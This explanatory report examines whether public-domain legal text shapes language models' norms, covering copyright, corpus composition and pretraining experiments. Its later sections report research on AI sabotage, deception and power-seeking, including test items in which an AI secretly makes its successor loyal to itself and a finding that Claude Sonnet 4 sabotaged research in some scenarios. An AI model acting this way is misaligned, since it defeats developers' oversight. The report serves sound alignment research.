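# Public-domain and openly licensed legal text as an influence on language models' norms

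## What would it mean for legal text to shape a model's norms?

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, called its training corpus. Most developers build that corpus from the public web, where much of the writing is under copyright. Some research groups instead collect only public-domain text, which has no copyright, and openly licensed text, which anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. Courts, legislatures and government agencies wrote much of the text that qualifies.

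Legal writing is full of norms, or standards for what people ought to do, such as who may give orders to whom, which facts about a person stay private, and what happens when somebody breaks a rule. Whether these norms carry over into a model's behaviour is an open question, and few experiments have tested it directly.

### How a language model is trained

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes it as training a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a corpus of unstructured text. Modern corpora contain trillions of tokens. At each step, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural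 logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss.

The training procedure does not mark any sentence as a rule to obey. Suppose that thousands of court orders refer to a child as "J.D." and never by a full name. Training on each order makes the model slightly more likely to use initials in similar contexts. It matters whether those contexts include only other court orders or also school reports and emails, but the loss does not show which.

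Some of the research on law uses BERT, an older kind of model that learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) surveys its legal uses. Researchers mostly use BERT and related models to classify and score text. These models do not hold conversations, so findings about them should be applied to chat assistants with some caution.

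Developers also decide the data mixture, which is the share of training text that comes from each source after they repeat some sources and cut others. If a corpus has 90 gigabytes of web text and 10 of judgments, and a developer uses half the web text once and all the judgments three times, the model trains on 45 gigabytes of web text and 30 of judgments. Judgments then rise from 10 per cent of the corpus to 40 per cent of the training text. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Pile of Law* when they trained a BERT-type model on legal documents. They sampled about 30 gigabytes evenly across their sources, so they used all of some small sources but only a small portion of the large ones.

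After pretraining, a developer can keep training a model to predict text from a chosen body of work, such as case law. This continued pretraining takes relatively little compute and makes a general model more familiar with a field. Post-training turns the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. At this stage, developers deliberately set the model's conduct, such as when to refuse a request for somebody's home address. Most users encounter a model only after post-training, which may hide the effects of its pretraining text.

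### Why so much legal text is free to use

The largest single reason is section 105 of the US copyright code, under which works of the United States government have no copyright in the United States. Govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* reproduces the section with the House of Representatives' explanatory report. The rule covers anything a federal officer or employee writes as part of official duties, published or not. However, agencies can let contractors and grant-holders keep copyright in what they write with federal money, and civilian teachers at the military academies own the copyright in their work for scholarly presses.

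Section 105 does not cover the statutes of Georgia or the judgments of a California court, since these are state works. The government edicts doctrine keeps them out of copyright instead. In *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2020), the Supreme Court of the United States held that officials with power to speak with the force of law cannot be authors, for copyright purposes, of what they write in the course of their duties. Mann explains in *Sharply divided bench rejects Georgia's copyright in annotations of Georgia statutes* that the doctrine had long covered judicial opinions and statutes. The court voted five to four to extend it to notes that Georgia's legislature had commissioned on its statutes.

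Notes that a private publisher adds to judgments can be copyrighted. Westlaw, a commercial research service, prints headnotes above each judgment, which are short summaries of the points of law written by its editors. ROSS Intelligence used them to train a competing product. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Authors Alliance, an advocacy group, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to a wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The judgments themselves stay free of copyright whoever is right, but a corpus builder has to strip out the headnotes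 or find copies without them.

Copyright rules for legal text vary more outside the United States. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, whose text WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) publishes, lets each member country decide how far to protect official legislative, administrative and legal texts. Countries may also exempt political speeches and speeches in legal proceedings from protection. The House report on section 105 notes that most other governments hold copyright in their works. The United Kingdom's Parliament releases Hansard, the record of its debates, on generous terms that Kandpal and colleagues liken to a Creative Commons attribution licence. But Henderson and colleagues found that BAILII, the online repository of British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store copies of them, and that the European Court of Human Rights requires written permission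 for commercial use. They acknowledge that their court material is mostly American as a result. In nearly all of this research, "legal text" means American legal text in English, which reflects American views on what a court should publish.

Text also becomes free to use when its copyright expires. When Kandpal and colleagues gathered their corpus in late 2024, American copyright had expired on books published before 1929, and the cutoff moves forward a year each January. Books that are free for this reason are therefore old, and so are the assumptions in them about race, sex and authority.

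A "public domain" label on a legal source deserves some suspicion. Henderson and colleagues apply it to court filings as a class, but private lawyers write most briefs, and according to the House report, government use of a private work does not affect its copyright. Exhibits are a bigger problem because they can include entire copyrighted books, as they did in a lawsuit over a parody of Dr. Seuss. Henderson and colleagues point out this case themselves, and suggest leaving filings out of training where a model might generate competing books or where the law has no fair use doctrine.

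### What the genres do with language

Greco and Tagarelli note that legal language is often treated as a sublanguage because of its distinct vocabulary and formal syntax. But lawmakers, judges and advocates write for different purposes, so there is no reason to expect their texts to affect a model in the same way.

Legislators use statutes to command, setting out in advance what everyone in some class must, may or must not do, typically with the word "shall". Agencies write regulations in the same way, though American agencies also publish long explanations of why they propose a rule. Statutes and regulations contain very little private information because they usually aren't about particular people. A model could be trained on a whole statute book and see thousands of orders and prohibitions, but almost no examples of someone deciding whether to print a person's name.

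In a judicial opinion, a judge justifies a decision by recounting what happened, stating the law and explaining why one side wins. Henderson and colleagues call the style of opinions more authoritative and less argumentative than that of other legal writing. Opinions also describe real people's injuries, debts and crimes, so they are the genre that most often combines a court's authority with private information about people.

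Briefs are written to persuade, and Henderson and colleagues added them to their collection to supply argumentative language. A brief is a poor guide to what its author believes, let alone to what the profession approves of. The researchers note that some lawyers feel obliged to use a stereotype when it may help a client. Most disputes also produce an opposing brief, written with equal confidence.

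Congressional hearings mix questions, testimony and speeches, and are meant to gather information and opinions as much as to persuade. Parliamentary debates are more clearly arguments. Elected members in both settings work under looser professional rules than lawyers do.

Patents have legal force, but most of their text describes engineering. An inventor explains how a device works, and a closing list of claims defines what others may not make without permission. Kandpal and colleagues classify millions of patent documents as government and legal text, so a corpus can look heavily legal by volume but contain much less writing about rights and duties than its size suggests.

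Courts may quote language they reject, which complicates how legal text shapes a model's norms. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court quoted a law that made interracial marriage a felony, then struck it down. A reader of the whole opinion can tell the court's words from the law's. Henderson and colleagues warn that a model with a 512-token window may get little except the quotation and learn from it as if the court meant it. Current models have far longer windows, which eases the problem, but they are still trained to predict the next token of a quoted command in the same way as any other text.

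### Knowledge, style and disposition

American federal courts generally require lawyers to replace a child's name with initials in the documents they file. A model trained on those documents and the rules that govern them might learn any of several things.

A model trained on legal text might learn a rule as knowledge, as style, or as a disposition, which is a tendency to act a certain way across situations. If it correctly explains how federal courts treat the names of minors, it shows knowledge of the rule. If a user asks for a draft order in a custody dispute and the model refers to the children as "J.D." and "M.D.", it shows the courts' style. Neither result establishes a disposition to withhold minors' names. To look for one, a researcher needs a setting far from any court. Suppose a user pastes in a teacher's notes on a playground fight and asks for a notice to all parents, without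 mentioning law or privacy. If the model leaves out the child's name, and does the same in many similar tasks, it has the disposition.

A model can show any of these without the others. It may recite the rule and then print the name in its next answer. It may use initials in anything that looks like a pleading and full names everywhere else, in which case it has learned what court papers look like. Or it may reliably withhold the name without being able to cite any rule.

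Even the playground test needs controls. The same model should still name a child who has won a chess prize when the school wants to congratulate her, and should name the head teacher who signs the notice. A model that deletes every name has learned a much cruder norm than the courts'. Court records could also have the opposite effect and make a model more willing to name people. American courts refer to children by initials but publish the names of most adult litigants, so their records repeatedly show a full name next to a bankruptcy or a conviction. It is not obvious which pattern would generalise.

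When researchers speak of a model's "norms", the term is most useful if it means dispositions of this kind. It need not imply that the model endorses anything.

### Two questions and four grades of evidence

One question is how training on legal text affects a model's behaviour. Another is whether legal filtering norms can guide the people who choose training data. These norms are the rules and habits that courts and agencies follow when deciding what to remove or withhold from a published record. They include redaction, the removal of details such as a birth date from an otherwise public document, and sealing, by which a court withholds a document or a whole case.

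Henderson and colleagues argue that researchers can treat legal rules as a minimum standard for filtering training data, without claiming that the rules are the best possible ones. Judges and legislators, they argue, have spent a long time weighing openness against harm under public scrutiny, while the filters in common use were ad hoc. Their argument could succeed even if legal text had no effect on a model's conduct. For example, a developer can apply a court's rule by deleting children's names from web pages, without training the model on any judgments. Legal text might also change a model a great deal even if the courts' rules proved useless for filtering web data.

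The available evidence on cause and effect comes in four grades. The weakest is a description of what a corpus contains, such as how many judgments it includes, which years they come from, and which details were removed. This shows what a model could have learned, but not what any model did learn.

Classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, are another source of evidence. If a classifier can predict from the rest of a document whether a court used a pseudonym (a substitute such as "Jane Doe"), then the court's practice leaves a regular pattern in the text, and a larger model could in principle learn it. But a language model in pretraining, unlike the classifier, isn't trained specifically for this task, and it may not use the pattern when it writes.

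Stronger evidence comes from training models on matched corpora and comparing their behaviour. Henderson and colleagues' legal model scored 75.0 on CaseHOLD, a test of legal reasoning, against 71.3 for a general BERT model of similar size. But their model also had a vocabulary fitted to legal documents and an unusually small learning rate, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the text. A clean design would hold the architecture, the vocabulary and the amount of training fixed and swap one slice of the corpus, putting judgments in one model and equally formal scholarly articles in the other. The articles are needed to distinguish an effect of law from an effect of formal prose. The researcher would also repeat each run from several random starting points, because even runs on identical data differ slightly. Kandpal and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of openly licensed corpora,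 but compared only the resulting models' capabilities.

The highest grade requires the difference to persist after post-training. To test this, the researcher gives both models the same post-training and repeats the tests. A difference that disappears would still matter to developers who build on base models, but users of the finished assistant would not encounter it.

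## How much legal text do these corpora contain, and how much does a model see?

The amount of legal text in a corpus is a poor guide to how much a model trains on, because developers filter and reweight the text before training. Government and legal documents make up about 15.5 per cent of the Common Pile, a corpus that Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, but about 8.5 per cent of the text used to train Comma v0.1-1T, a model built from that corpus. Nearly half of that 8.5 per cent is patents, and court decisions make up 1.9 per cent of the training text.

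### What each corpus admits

Pile of Law, which Henderson and colleagues released in 2022, contains about 256 gigabytes of text from 35 sources, nearly all of it legal or governmental. Judicial opinions are the largest source at about 79 gigabytes, or 31 per cent. Court filings make up another 70 gigabytes and commercial contracts 56. Federal and state codes and federal regulations together make up only about 10 gigabytes, or 4 per cent, so a model trained on the whole collection would learn mostly from text in which people apply rules, argue about them or bargain around them. To include some law in plain English, the researchers added posts from two Reddit forums on legal questions, keeping only those that had a well-rated answer and no profanity.

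Henderson and colleagues list a non-commercial licence for the collection of world constitutions and unknown licences for some company contracts and bar exam outlines, although they describe all this material as openly licensed. They rely on fair use for the items with unknown licences. They released the compilation under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms. The Open Definition, a widely used standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, does not count non-commercial licences as open. The judgments in the compilation are still in the public domain, and a company can collect them from the original sources.

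KL3M, a corpus of 132 million documents from 16 sources, has a stricter admission test. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) admits documents that had no copyright when they were written or have since entered the public domain. Any other document needs a licence that permits commercial use and adaptation. The project rejects share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms as the original. If giving credit is practical, it accepts licences that require only attribution. European Union documents qualify because one acknowledgement to one institution covers them all.

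The share-alike rule excludes Wikipedia. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, how a model developer could comply with its licence. The Foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Bommarito and colleagues also think share-alike terms would force developers to release any model trained on Wikipedia under the same licence. They acknowledge that the Foundation's reading does not settle the law, but left Wikipedia out to avoid the risk.

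Filings that companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, account for 74 million of KL3M's 132 million documents and about 72 per cent of its estimated tokens. Kandpal and colleagues describe the corpus as almost exclusively government documents, but companies write these filings and a government agency collects them. Court records supply about 7 per cent of the tokens and patents 6 per cent. The United States Code and the Code of Federal Regulations, the closest thing in the corpus to a rulebook, together supply less than 0.02 per cent.

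Some text of doubtful copyright status passes even KL3M's test. Bommarito and colleagues include millions of federal court filings partly because the Free Law Project, which archives them, dedicated its collection to the public domain. But the Free Law Project cannot give up the copyright that private lawyers hold in their filings. Kandpal and colleagues describe a related problem, "license laundering", in which someone, usually not the rights holder, redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence.

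The Common Pile contains about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Definition, which allows share-alike licences but not licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The corpus therefore includes share-alike sources such as Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. The researchers left out text generated by language models and several well-known datasets whose licence labels they did not trust.

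Five of the 30 sources are governmental or legal: patents, about 6.7 million American court decisions, publications of the US Government Publishing Office, documents that federal agencies post on Regulations.gov, and Hansard. The Publishing Office material includes congressional hearings, budget reports and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. There is no separate collection of lawyers' briefs, so most of the political and legal advocacy comes from legislators.

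A licence rule can change the share of legal text in a corpus without changing the amount. Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites together supply about 22 per cent of Comma's training text. If a developer dropped both because of their share-alike licences and changed nothing else, the government and legal share would rise from 8.5 per cent to nearly 11 per cent.

Several other corpora use similar rules:

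- The Open License Corpus contains 228 billion tokens of English from law, science, books, news and online conversation. Its criteria resemble the Common Pile's, but Kandpal and colleagues object that it includes posts from Hacker News, a technology forum with no open licence.
- Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. Kandpal and colleagues criticise it for not keeping full licence information for every document.
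- The German Commons contains 154.56 billion tokens of German and follows the Open Definition. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, started with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and kept only 70 billion after applying stricter licence and quality rules. Legal text makes up 1.94 per cent of the finished corpus and political text 2.31 per cent. Nearly all the legal text is court decisions, and the federal statutes are so short that they round to zero.
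- The GPT-NL Public Corpus supplies the public part of the training data for a Dutch government-funded model. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, exclude share-alike text because the law has not settled whether a model is an adaptation of its training data.

The legal share of the Dutch corpus depends heavily on which text is counted in the total. Papers from municipal councils make up 14.1 billion of its 36 billion Dutch tokens (39 per cent), and court rulings another 2.3 billion (6 per cent). But van Oort and colleagues also include 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of other languages, mainly German, so Dutch court rulings are only about 0.4 per cent of the whole corpus. The finished model also trained on licensed text from news publishers and other partners, which lowers the share further, before any reweighting.

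### From the Common Pile to Comma's training text

Kandpal and colleagues publish each source's size before and after filtering, and the number of times Comma's main training mixture goes through it. The legal share at each stage follows from these figures. A value of 0.25 in the fourth column means the mixture uses a quarter of the source.

| Source | Raw size (GB) | Filtered size (GB) | Passes | Share of raw corpus | Share after filtering | Share of mixture |
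|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1,003.4 | 661.1 | 0.25 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 4.1% |
| Court decisions | 78 | 77 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Government Publishing Office | 74.5 | 36.1 | 0.25 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Hansard | 10 | 9.6 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Regulations.gov | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All government and legal | 1,172 | 789 | | 15.5% | 42.9% | 8.5% |

The raw corpus is 7,558 gigabytes, of which 1,172 are government or legal text. Patents make up 1,003 of those, and the remaining government and legal text is only 2.2 per cent of the raw corpus.

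Filtering then raises the share to 42.9 per cent, mainly by removing large amounts of other text. Kandpal and colleagues kept only well-documented, educational computer code, which cut the largest source from 4,775 gigabytes to 260. Unofficial copies of wikis shrank from 438 gigabytes to 14, while the court decisions lost about 1 gigabyte.

The share of legal text falls again in the training mixture. It includes a quarter of the 661.1 gigabytes of filtered patent text, or 165.3 gigabytes. All five legal sources together make up 340 of the mixture's 3,997 gigabytes, or 8.5 per cent. Without patents, the share is 4.4 per cent, and a third of that is British parliamentary debate from Hansard. Hansard is an eighth the size of the court decisions, but Comma trained on it six times, so the mixture contains about three-quarters as much Hansard as court text.

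Court decisions make up only 1.9 per cent of the training mixture, but that is about 19 billion tokens, which covers the whole filtered collection once. A second model, Comma v0.1-2T, trained on the same mixture twice, so it saw the court decisions twice and Hansard twelve times. These amounts may be enough if a model picks up a norm after seeing a certain number of examples, but 1.9 per cent looks small if the effect depends on legal text's share of the training data. We can't tell from the corpus figures alone which is right.

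The last stage of Comma's training contained almost no law. Developers often finish with a "cool-down", in which they train on text they consider high-quality while gradually making smaller adjustments to the model. Comma v0.1-1T's cool-down lasted about 38 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues list 15 sources for it, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, Stack Exchange, code and recipes, but none of the five government and legal sources. Across the whole run, including this stage, the government and legal share was about 8.2 per cent.

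Some legal text probably got in through other sources. The cool-down includes a collection of ready-made tasks, one of which is CaseHOLD, the test of legal reasoning. About 31,000 of the 6.3 million papers in the main academic source have law as a subject. But neither CaseHOLD nor these papers are much like court records. A developer who wanted judicial writing to shape a model's norms at the end of training would have chosen a very different cool-down.

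Reweighting matters even when the whole corpus is about law. Henderson and colleagues used even sampling to train their legal BERT model. If each source had an equal quota, and larger sources filled the space that small ones left, judicial opinions would have fallen from 31 per cent of the corpus to roughly 8 per cent of the sample, while the short federal codes would have gained weight.

### Why the weights came out this way

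Kandpal and colleagues wanted the mixture to produce a capable model, so they estimated the quality of each large source by training a small model on that source alone. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained on 28 billion tokens. The researchers then ran standard tests on the models and used the scores to judge how heavily to weight each source. They repeated high-scoring sources up to six times in the mixture and included low-scoring ones once or only in part. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better.

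This procedure measures how much a source helps with particular tests, not its general quality. The tests include ARC, a set of school science questions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Patents on valves and rulings on disputed wills are of little help with most of these questions, and text that explains science to students is much more useful. Legal text therefore lost weight to sources that resemble the tests, and would have even if it strongly affected how a model treats private information.

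Size also mattered, because Kandpal and colleagues tested a source only if it had more than 7 billion tokens, so that 28 billion tokens of training would repeat it fewer than four times. The court decisions, patents and Publishing Office documents were large enough. The court decisions ended up with one pass, and the other two with a quarter of a pass each. Hansard and Regulations.gov were too small to test, but the researchers assumed that small sources were of high quality and gave them six passes. Comma's heavy exposure to parliamentary debate is therefore based on that assumption and not on a test score.

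There are good reasons to reduce patents in particular. Kandpal and colleagues point out that their wording and repetition differ greatly from ordinary language, and at full weight they would have made up over a third of the filtered text. But benchmark scores are a problem for research on norms because they evaluate each source as a whole. They don't separately measure the value of particular passages, such as those in which a judge explains why a witness should remain anonymous.

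In another run, the researchers changed the order of the data. The first third of training was two-thirds patents, the middle third used the normal mixture, and the last third favoured sources that help with the benchmarks. Over the whole run, government and legal text, nearly all of it patents, rose to about 26 per cent, three times its share in the normal mixture, while court decisions fell to well under 1 per cent. The model averaged 53.5 on the benchmarks, against 53.8 for a comparable model that used the normal mixture throughout. The extra patents made hardly any difference to the average, though the benchmark-friendly text at the end may have made up for any harm they did.

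Developers can also weight collections by risk. Van Oort and colleagues assess each collection's risks, including harmful language, personal information and poor quality, and expect to repeat high-risk collections less often. This makes conduct a factor in the weighting, but it could also reduce the weight of court records because they describe real people's troubles.

### What the model comparisons tested

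Kandpal and colleagues compared whole corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each, using the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). The model trained on KL3M had the lowest average score, 36.2. The Open License Corpus scored 37.3, Common Corpus 37.6, and the filtered and reweighted Common Pile 40.8, or 40.0 without its ready-made tasks. FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages with no licence requirement, scored highest at 43.7.

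These averages are one or two points higher than the averages of the seven individual scores that Kandpal and colleagues print beside them, which are 34.2 for KL3M, 39.2 for the Common Pile and 42.4 for FineWeb. An eighth test would explain the differences if every model scored about 50 on it. The three corpora rank in the same order either way.

The KL3M model's lower scores are not evidence that legal text makes models worse, because KL3M is mostly company filings and differs from FineWeb in almost every other respect as well. More than half of the gap between the two models comes from HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about daily life and physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, subjects that corporate annual reports seldom cover. On MMLU, the two models scored 26.3 and 29.1, where guessing would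 score about 25.

The full-sized Comma models, with 7 billion parameters each, show that openly licensed text can support a reasonably capable model. Comma v0.1-1T averaged 54.7 across eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Meta's LLaMA, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text without the licence restriction, averaged 53.4. Comma was much better at coding and much worse on HellaSwag. Comma v0.1-2T, trained for twice as long, averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2. Both Comma models were already well behind the best models of their size when they were released. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3.

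None of these tests measures norms in the sense of how a model tends to behave. The closest is SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in social situations. The KL3M model scored 38.0 on it and the FineWeb model scored 40.3. MMLU includes some questions on law, but they test only knowledge. The researchers did not test whether any model withholds a child's name, defers to an official or keeps to an inconvenient rule.

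Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on single sources, but used them only to decide how heavily to weight each source in the training mix. Going by the size rule, one of these models trained only on court decisions and another only on patents, with the same design and number of tokens. Comparing how the two handle names in a school report or an email would have been an easy first test of whether judicial writing changes a model's behaviour.

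## Can pretraining text change how a finished model behaves?

Pretraining text can change how a finished model behaves, sometimes greatly, but nobody has yet shown this with legal text. In experiments published in 2026, researchers added text about AI systems, animal welfare or invented rules. Text that closely described the behaviour being tested had the biggest effects, and later training often weakened these effects.

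### Two mechanisms and an objection

The simpler mechanism is that training makes a model more likely to continue a text the way similar training texts continued. For example, the court orders that call a child "J.D." make it more likely to use initials for children in similar documents. If this is the mechanism, the effect weakens as the context becomes less like a court's, and it doesn't depend on the model having a general trait.

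Text may also teach a model what kind of agent it is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that can infer the persona behind the first half of a document will predict the second half better, so pretraining favours learning many personas. Under the persona selection model, a hypothesis from Marks and colleagues (2026), post-training then selects one of these personas and refines it into the assistant. Pretraining text could therefore change the assistant by changing which personas the model learns or what it expects an AI assistant to do.

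Some evidence fits this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Directions extracted early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training, so post-training doesn't build these traits from nothing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters transferred some of the characters' traits to the assistant. This result matters for legal text because nearly all the characters in it are human.

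The main objection is that a model can predict a writer without adopting the writer's values. A model trained on fraud trials may be able to continue both the fraudster's emails and the prosecutor's closing speech, but we can't infer from either skill whether it will deceive a user. Opposing briefs are a clearer example, because the model is trained to predict both sides accurately. On this view, a model learns to produce many kinds of writing in pretraining, and post-training determines how the assistant uses that ability.

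Post-training cannot cover every situation, though. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining where its safety training has gaps. In one of their tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns whether the effects of pretraining text survive post-training and whether they extend to situations unlike those in the text.

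### Changing only the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained from scratch, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The main stage of pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with longer and higher-quality documents, added another 50 billion.

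The researchers trained one model on unaltered web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile machines, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other web text. For the rest, they used language models to write millions of articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1 per cent of its model's training text.

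The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one aligned with what the AI's developers intend and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers generated the added documents from the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote none for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices under a prompt that identifies the model as an AI.

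| Change to the text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Well-behaved AIs, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 19.9 |
| Well-behaved AIs, continued pretraining only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
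| Badly behaved AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Badly behaved AIs, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Badly behaved AIs, continued pretraining only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 44.7 to 9.2 per cent. The rate fell just as sharply on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to the questions used to write the documents. After identical post-training, the gap between the models on the article questions was still nearly 29 percentage points.

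Post-training, however, contained little about the behaviour being tested. Its 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers included safety examples, but these mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. OLMo 3, a public model of about the same size, scored 13.6 per cent on the article questions without the added documents, so developers can reach a similar result by other means.

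The researchers also tested adding the documents late, by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. This continued pretraining used about a tenth as much new text as adding it throughout and had a larger effect on the base model. After post-training, the late and early versions were close, at 14.4 and 12.4 per cent. A developer could therefore add such text to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

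The documents about badly behaved AIs had a less predictable effect. The model that received them throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the model trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the same kind of text late, the finished model behaved worse than the one trained on unaltered text. The early runs give some support to the objection about predicting writers, and the late runs give much less.

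The baseline of 44.7 per cent is hard to interpret. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent. The unaltered model was the most inclined to choose by position, and some of its misaligned choices may therefore reflect confusion. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers also trained each model only once and could not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

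The documents about well-behaved AIs hardly changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as extraversion. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. These novels supplied more tokens than the targeted documents but improved the test scores much less. They point out that novels consist mostly of plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents closely resembled the test. Both points apply to court judgments, which contain many pages of facts and procedure and don't closely resemble the test.

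OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a larger experiment with weaker results. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents, then gave it reasoning training with no safety content. The two versions still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, but by less than in the smaller models. In more realistic conversations, both versions did at least as well as a model that had seen neither set, and on one benchmark the version trained on the bad documents behaved better than the one trained on the good documents. When the model acted as an agent, there was no significant difference on average.

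OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the idea of misbehaviour more salient, which later training could use. If so, the model learned from the documents to recognise an issue, but not which side to take. Legal text could work the same way. A model that has seen many disputes over private facts may be quicker to notice that a fact is private, but no more inclined to withhold it.

### Compassion for animals

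In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested concern for animals, a value that ordinary post-training mostly ignores. Their documents looked like institutional reports and policy papers, and presented this concern as part of competent decision-making without telling the reader to care about animals. These documents are closer in form to government text than stories about AI are, although a government archive would not repeat one message so often.

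The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an existing assistant model from Meta, on about 2,500 documents and another copy on questions and answers with a similar message. Each copy then answered 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and another language model graded the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the other scored 40.4 per cent.

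Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap closed partly because the question-and-answer copy improved, so the documents may still have had some effect. Only a comparison with an untreated model given the same later training could show whether they did.

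The early advantage is also hard to attribute to the document format, because the document-trained copy received about 27 times as many relevant tokens. In addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and its documents produced higher scores than documents by two other models. It may simply have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

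In another comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animals and a control, by a matched procedure, on documents about urban density. The first model scored 55.7 per cent on the animal test, against 44.8 for the control. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this difference remained after further instruction training. So a value can spread beyond the subject of the text, at least when every document repeats it.

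Linking compassion for animals to AI strengthened the effect. The researchers trained two base models on 5,400 documents each. One set covered only animal welfare, and the other also included the claim that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The model trained on the second set showed noticeably more compassion, as the persona account would predict. Court records contain almost no text that links values to AI in this way.

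Tice and colleagues found that their effect largely survived later training, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that theirs faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest theirs faded more because they trained an existing assistant instead of a base model. That can't be the whole explanation, because conventional instruction training also greatly reduced compassion in the models they trained from a base model. They also used only about 5 million tokens of documents, which may be another reason.

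### Adding reflections from the start

Minder and colleagues kept the original documents and inserted short comments into them. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant, and had a language model use it to comment on about 10 per cent of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. These included everything a classifier rated harmful, plus an equal amount of benign text. At a random point in each document, the language model added a first-person reflection on the preceding text, citing articles of the constitution where relevant. A marker for the assistant preceded each reflection. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 per cent of the training text.

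The researchers trained several 3-billion-parameter models. One had the reflections in its training data throughout pretraining, another had them only in midtraining, and an ordinary model had them in neither stage. The researchers then post-trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant wrote in the same voice as the reflections.

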